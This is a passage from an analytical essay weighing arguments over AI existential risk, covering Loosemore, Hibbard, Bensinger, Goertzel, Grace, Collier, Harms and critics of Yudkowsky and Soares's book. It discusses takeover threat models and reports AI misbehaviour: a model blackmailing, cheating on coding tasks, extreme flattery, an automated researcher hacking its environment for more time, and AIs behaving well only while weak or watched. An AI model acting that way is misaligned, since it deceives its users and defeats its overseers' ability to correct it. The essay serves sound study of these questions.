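Hibbard wrote that a failure in a weaker design would show only that Yudkowsky needed the weak design to make his case. That is a fair rule for anyone who argues from examples. Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He commented separately only on the first item, where he wanted Hibbard to replace "recognize" with "classify in the same way humans do".

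He distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a human face, since the two picture files differ, but it may still put both in the category it is trying to produce. The pictures don't determine whether it will, and neither do labels on other pictures, as he later argued by counting possible concepts. The army could have used the same photographs to train a network to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, and a network that learned to spot tanks instead would have seemed just as wrong.

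Hibbard replied that people agree closely about what a human is and rely on that agreement whenever they talk. A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as they do, he wrote, "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". He is probably right about what such a mind could learn. But this condition requires a reward that really depends on human agreement, and the designers have to supply it while the AI is still too weak to help them. The contradiction Hibbard points to rules out only a galaxy-controlling AI that can't tell a drawing from a face, so one that can tell them apart could still get its reward from drawings.

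### Loosemore's infallible machine

Loosemore went further than Hibbard by describing the kind of machine he thought the storytellers had in mind, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge in "atoms", each standing for something identifiable in the world. Logical rules join the atoms into statements, give each statement a degree of truth and derive new statements from old ones. A separate goal system holds the machine's goals as statements of the same kind and breaks them into smaller goals. It also assigns a numerical utility to every possible state of the world. In the usual notation, the machine takes the action *a* that maximises the sum over all states *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to the state and U(*s*) is the state's utility.

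Loosemore's argument against this machine has four steps:

1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have vague edges, new information overturns old, its probabilities contain errors, and it must cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop.
2. In the scenarios, the machine decides on the dopamine drip and will not reconsider, even when its own engineers tell it that a programming error has led it there. Loosemore calls this refusal the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
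3. The machine therefore knows that it is fallible and must act as if it were not. Loosemore regards this as a contradiction at the core of the design.
4. A machine that could ignore so much evidence about the drip would have ignored evidence on other occasions too, all through its development, and so could never have become superintelligent.

He added that if anyone got close to building such a machine, it would notice the contradiction and recommend its own redesign to avoid becoming unstable, whatever it thought of human values. This was his answer to people who accused him of expecting machines to share our morals.

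Loosemore cited a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm as evidence that others assumed the doctrine. The chapter describes a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power and follows only the precise wording of its instructions. He also said in the comments that Omohundro had readily accepted at the 2014 symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the machines they were discussing, though this is only Loosemore's account of the conversation.

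Loosemore's alternative is what he called Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Many simple units influence one another, and an individual unit need not stand for anything in particular. The system thinks by settling into a state that satisfies as many of its weak constraints as it can. It may break a weak constraint if enough others outweigh it. In the textbook version, each unit *s* is either +1 or −1, and a weight *w* for each pair sets how strongly the two units support or oppose each other. The network changes its units to lower an "energy", E = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ. Each broken constraint raises the energy a little. On this account, people looking at a scene settle on an interpretation that fits many small clues together, and no single clue decides it. Loosemore expected the goals of such an AI to work the same way, so that no single statement's wording could make everything go wrong.

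He pointed out that nobody had built a general AI of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences already existed in the form of humans. The comparison shows that general intelligence doesn't need a logic engine. It shows less about machines, because he admitted that nobody had built a general AI of the swarm kind either. Humans also share a body, an evolutionary history and a human childhood, any of which might explain why most of them don't act like the machines in the scenarios. Today's large neural networks look more like his swarm than his logic engine, but that resemblance alone does not make them safe.

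### Four failure modes

In the 2015 thread, Loosemore said that all the scenarios relied on an AI that could not apply a huge range of contextual constraints to its plans. He proposed an AI that always applied them. He challenged Yudkowsky's side to name any failure mode that could get past them, and a commenter offered four.

| What the AI does | Loosemore's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing useful, because no plan satisfies every constraint | Weak constraints never all have to hold at once |
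| Weighs the constraints wrongly and sterilises everyone, to please those who want humanity to die out | Thousands of constraints would have to fail at the same moment, independently of one another |
| Weighs them correctly, by some standard, and sterilises people of low intelligence or with genetic abnormalities | The commenter does not explain why the constraints against forced sterilisation did not count |
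| Weighs them correctly and rewrites the minds of people with minority ethical views | The same objection, with a different set of constraints missing |

The commenter predicted that Loosemore would dismiss the last two by saying that the AI "wouldn't do something so dumb", and accused him of building that into his definition of superintelligence. Loosemore denied saying this.

His first answer is correct, since the commenter had described strong constraints. The second depends on the word "independently". Suppose an AI has 1,000 constraints of equal weight, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least half are wrong is less than one in 10^200. But if all 1,000 come from one training process that has a 10 percent chance of a systematic bias, the chance that they all lean the wrong way is 10 percent. The tank story, true or not, describes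 a systematic bias, since the same weather pattern ran through all the training photographs. So the design protects an AI much better against scattered mistakes than against a mistake in how people trained it.

On the third and fourth, the commenter replied that the AI had considered the constraints against sterilisation but other constraints had outweighed them, as they have for many intelligent people. This is a strong point against Loosemore's theory, which uses human beings as the working model for the type of AI he recommends. American states forcibly sterilised around 60,000 people in the twentieth century, under laws that respected scientists supported.

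Loosemore returned to the example of vision, where the clues in a scene nearly all come to agree. The commenter replied that object recognition has a right answer to train towards, and asked what the AI would be trained to do in ethics. The commenter also claimed that friendliness has no energy minimum, which goes too far, because a network of this kind will settle somewhere. But where it settles depends on the weights, and nothing in the architecture makes the weights match what decent people care about.

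Loosemore's claim that the AI "would not do that" therefore doesn't follow from the design. At least in these answers, he based it on the assumption that the AI already has the constraints most of us have, at roughly the same strength, and not on a definition of intelligence. He was entitled to part of that assumption, because in the scenarios he was attacking, the designers did their best. But the dispute is about whether their best effort would succeed. The commenter didn't show that it would fail either, having named four bad results without saying how training would produce any of them.

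### Doubting a conclusion without doubting the goal

Another commenter thought Loosemore had given his doctrine the wrong name, because the scenarios require an AI that never doubts its goal, and such an AI can still doubt its reasoning. In the formula for Canonical Logical AI, new evidence changes the probabilities P but has no way to change the utilities U.

The commenter imagined a nanny whose goal is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a state recorded in its training data. It will listen to advice about how best to do this, and it can accept that its plans often go wrong. If someone tells it about true happiness or human rights, it learns about people but not about brain chemistry. It can know that it makes mistakes, that its programmers never intended this, and that the drip still gets the highest score. These facts are compatible, so Loosemore's contradiction disappears.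 Similarly, we know why natural selection gave us sexual desire, yet we use contraception without feeling that we have made an error.

The contradiction does apply to a different kind of AI, one that aims to do what its programmers mean but refuses to revise its first guess about what that is. Such an AI ignores evidence that bears directly on its goal, and Loosemore is right to call that bad reasoning. Muehlhauser's phrase "motivations of benevolence" suggests exactly this kind of AI, so some of the confusion was not Loosemore's fault.

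Loosemore had two answers. The first was that the doctrine was only a label for behaviour other people had described, in which an AI knows that its programming is bad and the result catastrophic, but its wiring makes it go ahead anyway. A critic in the thread pointed out that the essay describes a slightly different AI, one that cannot consider that its reasoning has gone wrong. Loosemore saw no substantial difference, and blamed any vagueness on the people who had proposed such an AI. But the fourth step of his argument depends on the difference. An AI that can't notice its own errors might well stay too incompetent to be dangerous, whereas one that notices them but has a bad goal has no obvious handicap.

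His second answer was that the line between final and instrumental goals is artificial. Everyone agrees that an AI will revise an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means, when the evidence shows that it isn't working. So the designers could make friendliness an instrumental goal and let the evidence correct it. Asked what the final goal would then be, Loosemore suggested a long, vague and generous statement of what friendliness involves, including something about not going to extremes, though he didn't believe goals written in language would work anyway. That statement would itself be a final goal, so nothing could correct it if it were wrong. Loosemore preferred to drop the special status of the final goal and rely on a mass of constraints. That is a real alternative, because such an AI doesn't maximize a single number, but the designers still have to get the constraints right.

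### Knowing and caring

The other main reply predates the thread. It came in 2013, when Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. That version held that a machine too confused to tell pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to avoid frying its own circuits. Bensinger granted that a superintelligence would understand what people want, perhaps better than they do, but he summarized his reply as "the genie knows, but doesn't care".

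His reasoning depends on the order of events. Programmers write the first version of the AI, the seed, before either they or the seed understand human values well. The superintelligence that grows out of it will understand them but will act on whatever goals the seed passed on. The programmers could tell the seed to become friendly as soon as it is clever enough to know what that means. But they would have to code this instruction too, by giving the seed a test of what counts as friendly, and if the test is slightly wrong, the superintelligence will see the mistake and have no reason to correct it. Writing a correct test would require solving the problem that the instruction was supposed to avoid. Some critics think this reply replaced an earlier warning about machines that misunderstand us, though Yudkowsky's 2006 distinction between telling things apart and classifying them was already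 close to the reply.

Hibbard had encountered a shorter version of the argument in an exchange of letters, the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). He and Muehlhauser agreed that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence could learn human values. Muehlhauser added that "capability does not imply motivation". He thought getting the first superintelligence to adopt those values would be like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

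Hibbard's answer did not depend on the AI correcting itself. He argued that nearly all reasonable people, despite their many disagreements, rank human extinction as the worst outcome or close to it. Any sensible way of combining their values into a utility function should therefore do the same, and an AI with that function would not take people apart for their atoms. Muehlhauser objected that some philosophers do prefer a painless extinction to continued suffering, and that designers would still have to specify what counts as a human. Hibbard eventually accepted that poorly specified utility functions would bring serious risks, and said the question was how narrow a target designers had to hit to avoid extinction. This is a better question than whether the AI is stupid, because if the target is wide, designers with an imperfect grasp of human values may still hit it.

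Loosemore called the line about the genie incoherent. But elsewhere in the 2015 thread he said that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the behaviour in the scenarios. He did not worry about them because he thought they would misbehave in the same way throughout their development and never learn enough to outsmart anyone. This is a forecast about which machines will become powerful, a weaker claim than the essay's charge of logical incoherence. It may be right, but it needs evidence from engineering.

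There is also a reason to doubt it. A machine that learns will correct its false beliefs about steel when its bridges fall down, but no such failure will correct a wrong goal. Bensinger made much the same point when he said that it is easy to have a machine learn reasoning from reality and hard to have it learn ethics that way. Only people can correct the goal, by noticing bad behaviour while they can still change the machine. The possibility of such correction gives Loosemore's forecast some support, as long as the machine does not behave well merely because it is weak or because someone is watching.

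One commenter suggested that there may be little danger if the same software both understands human values and carries out plans. On this view, if separate software does each job, the AI can understand those values without being guided by them. Loosemore's design is of the first type, since its goals and thoughts settle through the same mechanism. But a con artist uses one brain both to work out what his victims want and to rob them. Sharing software reduces the danger only if knowledge of what people want also constrains what the AI does to them.

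Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in any real system. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that these values help them pick out what is relevant. Heylighen says an intelligence without them would face the frame problem: it would have to consider so many possibilities that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function. He concludes that instrumental convergence also fails. But an AI doesn't need the best possible plan to do harm, and an approximate plan for a crude goal might be enough. Heylighen himself says that reducing complex requirements to a simple measure leaves out countless unstated conditions and exposes the system to severe side effects. So the impossibility of computing a realistic utility function is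 also a reason to expect bad goals from designers who use simple measures.

Alexander Kruel, a blogger and critic of MIRI, put a harder question to Bensinger. To work at all, a dangerous AI has to care about many things, such as holding accurate beliefs and not getting caught, so why should it be so much more difficult to make it care about what people mean? Kruel also pointed out that each generation of software had been better than the last at understanding its users and doing what they meant. The scenario requires a generation that understands people superbly but is catastrophically worse than every earlier one at doing what they want, and Kruel asked what would happen in between.

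Bensinger replied that it is fairly easy to get an AI to care about something but hard to get it to care about the right thing, and that small errors ruin friendliness much more easily than they ruin intelligence. Another commenter said that no program cares what its users mean, and that each feature works only because people develop and test it until it does. That describes software well, but it doesn't explain why the testing should stop working. Kruel expected Bensinger to answer that a seed AI would make itself enormously powerful so quickly that nobody could test the stages in between. Kruel wrote that he would fully agree about the risks if he believed in such a seed AI, but he didn't, and Caplan rejected the same premise.

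Kruel described his argument, which he believed Loosemore had also been making, as "just one specific point" that had little bearing on the risks of AI in general. He thought people might cause an extinction with AI well below the superhuman level. Loosemore ended his essay by saying that AI does have dangers, but not the ones in these scenarios. Hibbard worried most about an AI that accurately knows the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominates everyone else on their behalf. Such an AI would not be mistaken about what its owners want, so the objection that a superintelligence would know better does not apply to it.

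## The view that stories stand in for a missing theory

Hibbard and Loosemore tried to refute what they took to be the premise behind the disaster scenarios. Other critics complain that they can't find any premises. In their view, people who warn about AI tell stories because they have no theory, so critics who answer the stories never reach a claim that could be proved wrong.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

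Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, made this complaint about MIRI, whose name was then the Singularity Institute. He was an adviser to the institute and had been its director of research. He also led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad abilities of a human. The Scary Idea was that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this. In the essay, which IEET also carried, he put one together himself:

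1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for the real ones.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

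Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows from these premises. He found the first plausible, though he noted that greater intelligence might bring empathy. He doubted the second, because human values have changed a great deal over time and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after AGI had gradually advanced to the point where it was obviously as capable as a very intelligent human. He had no firm view on the fourth.

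There was an argument, which Goertzel reconstructed in a few lines, but he couldn't find a careful case for its last three premises. He wrote that showing something scary to be possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely. Yudkowsky's four statements of 2016 overlap with much of the reconstruction, which suggests that it was fair.

Goertzel had a stake in the answer, since anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would want him to stop work, and many of his readers told him so. He proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their abilities. People could then form a theory from the results and decide whether to go further. He recognised that believers in the Scary Idea would expect a toddler to take off before anyone had the theory. His plan is therefore a sensible way to test the other premises only if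 the third premise is false, at least for early systems.

Goertzel returned to the complaint in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), objecting, as Caplan's reader did later, that designers do not pick minds at random. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human architecture, then raise it in a caring way.

Kaj Sotala thought this was a valid complaint and drafted an answer on LessWrong, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. He set out to show that an AGI built and raised as Goertzel wanted would still have a very large chance of being unfriendly. His eight premises include the familiar points that an AGI may know what people meant without caring, and that it may learn the wrong concept from examples. He added that people will at some point lose control of the AGI, that nobody has satisfactory definitions of everyday concepts, and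 that people will be unable to check which concepts the AGI has learned. He argued that the AGI may then exploit any difference between its concepts and theirs, with likely catastrophic results.

One reader complained that Sotala had taken an informal discussion and numbered the paragraphs "to make it seem deep and formal", without defining an AGI. Another pointed out that Google Maps finds the right McDonald's without sharing our concept of a restaurant. A third used the same style of reasoning to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. This reader argued that most random programs crash, so the only minds worth discussing are those that can improve themselves without destroying themselves, and that the simplest goal that prevents self-destruction might also forbid harm to living things in general. The reader called this the "Greenpeace by default" argument and considered it as baseless as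 the Scary Idea. It could be answered only because it had steps, and someone answered it well by saying that instrumental convergence gives a mind a reason to preserve itself, but not to preserve all life.

Numbering the premises showed which ones matter most to the argument. Since Sotala began from Goertzel's own design, the objection about random minds no longer applied. Sotala's conclusion depends heavily on the premise that any difference in concepts is likely to be catastrophic, but he doesn't specify in the outline how large a difference has to be. Goertzel had already questioned much the same premise when he doubted that human values are fragile.

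### The Mechanize essay

Fifteen years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a harsher version of the charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work environments for training AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, which would end that business. The three open their essay by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Their interest in the outcome is a good reason to check their examples, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

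In the book's chapter on why training will give AIs the wrong goals, the three found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research". The book's online appendix comes closer to empirical research, with six cases of real AIs behaving badly, including blackmail by one model, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, extreme flattery from ChatGPT after an update, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

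Yudkowsky and Soares say the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are rare, and that they are distinctly human, since Hitler was a human being. In a line-by-line reply to the essay on LessWrong, S.K. thought some of the behaviour really was alien, citing a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had its users post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. added that human drives would be little comfort, because giving AIs good values might then be no easier than stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis.

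People have done nearly every kind of bad thing, so the "human drives" theory fits almost any misbehaviour. The "alien drives" theory does too, if "alien" means only that the designers didn't want the behaviour. To tell the theories apart, each side would have to say in advance what it expects an AI to do that the other side does not expect.

The essay also explains why parables are hard to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares do not state their premises clearly, so a critic has to guess which parts of a story they mean as claims about AI. In the appendix, they respond to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly by imagining someone who tries to enslave young dragons. The dragons will roast their owner once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can know whether slow growth would make dragons safer, because there are no dragons. The parable also assumes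 its conclusion, that the owner learns nothing useful while the dragons are small.

Readers can extract the premises, however. S.K. summarised the book's argument chapter by chapter in a few sentences, and MIRI had published *The Problem*. A fairer complaint is that the book has many more words of parable than of evidence for its premises.

Barnett and his co-authors also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, or predict that AI with such abilities would be easy to make friendly. The theory would most naturally lead one to expect AIs that plot to kill everyone. Yet the three critics wrote in November 2025 that people "rarely, if ever" caught an AI doing so, though millions used these systems every day in situations their training had not covered. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of responding to each such fact by saying that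 their theory was always compatible with it.

The defence here is that developers train a chatbot repeatedly until it talks in a friendly way, so its friendly talk reveals little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust the coworker after knowing many coworkers, hardly any of them poisoners, and we have no such experience of AIs that could overpower us. S.K. also pointed out that no existing AI could survive on its own or take over the world, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. That may well be true, but if the theory predicts good behaviour from every AI too weak to win, then good behaviour can't count against the theory until it is too late.

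The three would accept a theory that had evidence behind it and made testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence. They take flattery and reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task) seriously as future risks because present AIs already do both. They expect developers to fix problems as they appear, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They argue that powerful AIs will go through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are hard to shut off but can't take over the world.

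Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory is false, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that nothing could show it to be false. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, they write, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so developers come much closer to getting what they train for. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that developers adjust those connections through a simple scoring rule, so they have much less control than it seems. Experiments could help settle this disagreement about how training works. The charge of untestability applies better to how Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory than to the theory itself.

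### Testing a claim about machines that do not exist

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is falsifiable because someone could build a superintelligence and people could survive. But nobody should want to test the claim that way, so the case for it has to rest on premises that people can check beforehand.

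Another commenter on the forum thought it "silly" to answer an argument about future systems by saying that there is no empirical evidence. If certain risks follow logically from the existence of a future machine, we don't need to have seen such a machine. This is right, but most of the argument's premises are factual, and logic can't show that they are true.

Physicists faced a similar problem before the first nuclear test in 1945, when some of them asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not find out by trying it, so they calculated from what they knew about collisions between nitrogen nuclei and how quickly hot gas loses energy. They concluded that the reaction would not sustain itself. Although nobody had yet set off such a device, their claim was scientific because they had reasons from other experiments to trust the numbers.

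Some of MIRI's premises can be given this kind of support. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes an example from the book's online material in which an AI learns to paint a barn red. The AI may come to want red barns, but it may equally come to want smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since all of these accompanied success in training. Researchers can find out which goal an AI has learned by putting it in a situation where each goal would lead it to act differently.

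A forum commenter recalled a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky deserves no credit for predicting such failures, because researchers had seen them before MIRI existed. That seems fair, but it also means that the premise has support from researchers who had no theory of doom to defend.

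It is harder to test whether an AI would try to seize power once it could. Harms does not expect current models to think seriously about seizing power in their written reasoning, because training would not have rewarded such thoughts and the models have little strategic awareness. He does expect them to seek power in small, local ways, and mentions an automated researcher from the company Sakana that hacked its environment to get more time for its work. Barnett and his co-authors asked for this kind of prediction about early systems. Harms also expects the first real thoughts of takeover to sound benevolent, for instance that the AI should expand its reach to help more people. This prediction will be difficult to check, because a harmless AI might have the same thought.

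### Collier and Harms on the missing premise

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review published in *Asterisk* magazine in September 2025, finds a different fault in the book. Collier worries about superintelligence herself and thinks Yudkowsky's old blog posts contain a coherent argument. But she says the book leaves out the premise that argument depends on, a fast takeoff in which AI jumps from below human level to far above it. She counted two sentences about it in the introduction. Without such a jump, she argues, developers can learn from their failures with weaker AIs, and it no longer follows that humanity gets only one attempt. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

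Collier also called the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The book argues from the fact that developers grow AIs, but she says Yudkowsky already expected AIs to have strange values in 2006, when he thought programmers would design them by hand. If the conclusion is the same either way, the fact that AIs are grown can't support it much.

Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that, as he recalled, the older argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to write a process that would find them. On this account, Yudkowsky had one reason for pessimism about hand-built AIs and now has another for grown ones. That is possible, but the new reason then needs its own evidence, because evidence for the old one doesn't support it.

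He also went through a list of the book's main points and found none that needed a fast takeoff. Even the Sable story, he noted, has no runaway self-improvement until the AI already controls the planet. He compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where much of what we learned from earlier space missions would help, but we would still have only one chance.

In the comments, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording about takeoff but still thought the argument needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. She objected most to how certain Yudkowsky and Soares were. She would agree that there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, but they had set out to show that no one's plans can work. She and another commenter then argued about whether Sable had thought of acquiring new skills before the night of its escape, and how many inventions lay behind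 its new powers. They could settle this only by checking the text of the book, and they would learn nothing about real AIs by doing so.

The asteroid comparison shows less than Harms suggests. He defines the "It" of the title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so by definition there is no chance to try again after the first failure. Collier asks how much practice on weaker AIs would help, and Harms agrees that it would probably help somewhat. She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. Biologists had told her that the kind of bioengineering in such stories would take many slow experiments. Both disagreements are narrower than the one about whether the book has an argument, and evidence could bear on both.

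Harms also answered the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had complained about the book's "annoying habit of giving metaphors and parables instead of arguments". Harms thought the book gave simple arguments and then spent many words on intuitions because newcomers find those most useful. He conceded that the main text does not explore every difference between evolution and AI training.

The Bulldog had also broken the case into five stages and estimated the probability of each. The first three estimates were a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training with human feedback fails to make them safe, and a 30 percent chance that better methods then fail too. The last two were a 40 percent chance that people do not shut the AIs down after an alarming near miss, and an 80 percent chance that the AIs can then disempower everyone.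 Multiplying the five gives about 2.6 percent.

Harms called this an instance of the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages and giving each a moderate probability. Dividing the future into stages can also make disaster look likely. If we guess that humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, that implies a 63 percent chance of disaster. Harms pointed out that the Bulldog's reasons for trusting better methods included more reinforcement learning, which had already failed by that stage. If that failure makes the better methods 60 percent likely to fail too, the total doubles to about 5.2 percent. Either figure may be far off, but Harms could say exactly which step he disputed and why.

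He was less persuasive about the authors' confidence. He wrote that it came from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and that a layperson would be mistaken to become as pessimistic as they are after reading one short book. This means the book alone does not justify the certainty of its title, which is much of what Collier argued.

### Grace's attack on the premises

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, had already taken a more direct approach. Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, did not complain that the argument was missing. She wrote out what she took it to be and looked for holes. The "x-risk" of her title is existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that humanity would never recover from. The argument makes three claims:

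1. Any given superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The goals of such AIs will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe.
3. AIs like this would be able to take control of the future from people.

On the first, she argues that "goal-directed" has more than one meaning. Companies will want AIs that get things done, which is a reason to expect AIs that are goal-directed in a weak sense. The danger comes from AIs that are goal-directed in a much stronger sense and treat every resource in the universe as a means to their ends. An AI could work hard to make Walmart profitable without ever considering nanotechnology that controls people's brains. If the stronger kind is hard to steer, customers have a reason to avoid it. A scenario is unlikely to expose this gap because the storyteller decides which kind of AI to include.

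On the second point, Grace uses *d* for the distance between the values that people try to give an AI and the values it ends up with. People's own values differ, so *d* does not have to be zero for the future to go about as well as it would under some other human. Sotala's draft left open how large *d* can safely be. Grace suspects that training can make it very small, and points to neural networks that generate pictures of faces. Someone listing human values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child may draw a face without a nose, but a network trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose.

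One reply is that producing a typical face is easier than searching for the image that a network scores as most like a face, which may not look like a person at all. A powerful AI might search in the same way for the outcome that scores highest by its values. Grace allows that *d* could be almost anything if training produces an AI that only pretends to share our values.

She doubts the third claim because human power may come more from society than from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than any one person might therefore be no match for a whole society. She adds that AIs will probably be better than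 people at sharing knowledge and coordinating, which weakens this argument.

After each gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if that gap matters. In one sketch, AIs make films, direct traffic and trade shares, and none shows any wish to control the universe. These sketches are scenarios too, but each illustrates a stated gap in the argument, so a reader can reject the sketch and still examine the gap.

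*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* considers all three claims likely, but says that a change of mind about any one of them would change its overall view of the risk. Suppose someone gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then 51 percent. If Grace persuades this person to lower the second claim to 40 percent, the total falls to 26 percent. That lowers their confidence in a whole family of disasters, including ones nobody has thought of. Ruling out a single scenario, such as an AI putting people in jars, might not change any of the three estimates.

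However, a gap in an argument does not refute it, and Grace said the gaps she identified might be fillable. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, thought that existing work had already addressed some of her points and that the others did not apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Defenders may improve an argument, and when they have written out its premises, everyone can see what has changed.

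Some versions of the argument omit Grace's first claim. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses one with only two premises: AIs will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Doubts about goal-directedness do not directly refute this version, since the second premise includes no account of how AIs would destroy humanity. But anyone not already worried about powerful AI would want an argument for that premise, and the argument would probably have to bring back much of what Grace criticised.

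## Whether the claim changes when an example is answered

Replacing a weak premise with a better one is normal in any field. It becomes a bait-and-switch when people don't disclose the change and still rely on the agreement they gained with the old premise. Critics have accused those who warn about AI of at least five such switches. The accusations concern different texts, and some are much fairer than others.

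### Efficiency and the programmers' brains

Loosemore accuses Yudkowsky of assuming a hidden rule that puts efficiency above everything else. The accusation rests on one sentence from 2011, in which Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a preference such as "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code". The AI might best fulfil this preference by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore wrote that Yudkowsky "hints" that the AI would do this because ignoring the checking code is more efficient.

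The sentence Loosemore quotes doesn't mention efficiency, and the AI it describes doesn't need to care about efficiency. Suppose the best honest revision of the code would raise the programmers' satisfaction to 90 out of 100, and rewiring the programmers would raise it to 100. An AI that maximises satisfaction will choose the rewiring even if it takes a thousand times as much work. Loosemore's remedy of making efficiency a second-class goal would make this AI more willing to do the extra work.

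The charge fits Muehlhauser's jars example better, because his AI "might find it easier" to rewire people to be happy in jars than to build them a utopia. But even an AI that didn't mind hard work would leave people as they are only if the utopia scored higher than the jars on its measure of happiness.

Yudkowsky assumed that the AI tries to make satisfaction as high as possible, and Loosemore could have attacked that assumption. Loosemore was thinking of a component that blocks every plan until the programmers approve it. But Yudkowsky didn't switch claims, because he stated his assumption openly with the word "maximize" and used "e.g." to introduce the preference as one design among others. He also didn't claim in that sentence that no checking code could ever work.

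### "They might not do it"

Loosemore's other accusation concerns whether designers would use a fix. He thought nobody could dismiss his fixes by saying that programmers might not install them, because the warnings he was answering are about designers who try to make an AI safe and fail.

Whether he is right depends on what "trying" includes. The claim might be that the AI goes wrong even if the designers install every fix anyone could ever name, including fixes people would think of only after the disaster. Or it might be that the designers install every fix anyone has thought of by the time they switch the AI on, and it goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw.

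Someone who claims that every fix we can name would fail can't defend that claim by saying that programmers might not install one. If Loosemore's fix would make the AI safe, the claim is false whether or not anyone installs it. If the fix would block only one failure mode, the defender should assume it is installed and explain what would go wrong next. Loosemore's charge holds against anyone who claims that the designers' best efforts must fail but whose argument depends on a poor effort.

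Answering individual examples doesn't refute the claim that people will fail to foresee some failures. Suppose a design has 200 failure modes and people foresee 190 of them in time. A critic can describe a working fix for each of the 190, but the AI still has ten ways to cause a disaster. The commenter who called the scenarios illustrative was making this kind of claim, and never said that programmers would ignore a fix they knew about. But the commenter can no longer use Loosemore's own examples, because a failure isn't unforeseen once someone has described it and its remedy in print.

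Some people expect designers to leave out known fixes to save money or beat a competitor. Months before the 1984 leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, managers at the pesticide plant had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep a toxic chemical cool. The expectation that AI designers will act similarly is a serious reason to worry, but it is a claim about companies and incentives. A story in which the designers do their best doesn't support that claim, and anyone who relies on the claim should say so at the start.

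Loosemore's comment also changes the claim. It begins with a warning about what an AI "could" do, but a few lines later he treats this as a warning that engineers would fail however hard they worked at the problem. The second claim is far stronger and much easier to refute, and in the comment he quotes nobody who had made it.

### From understanding to caring

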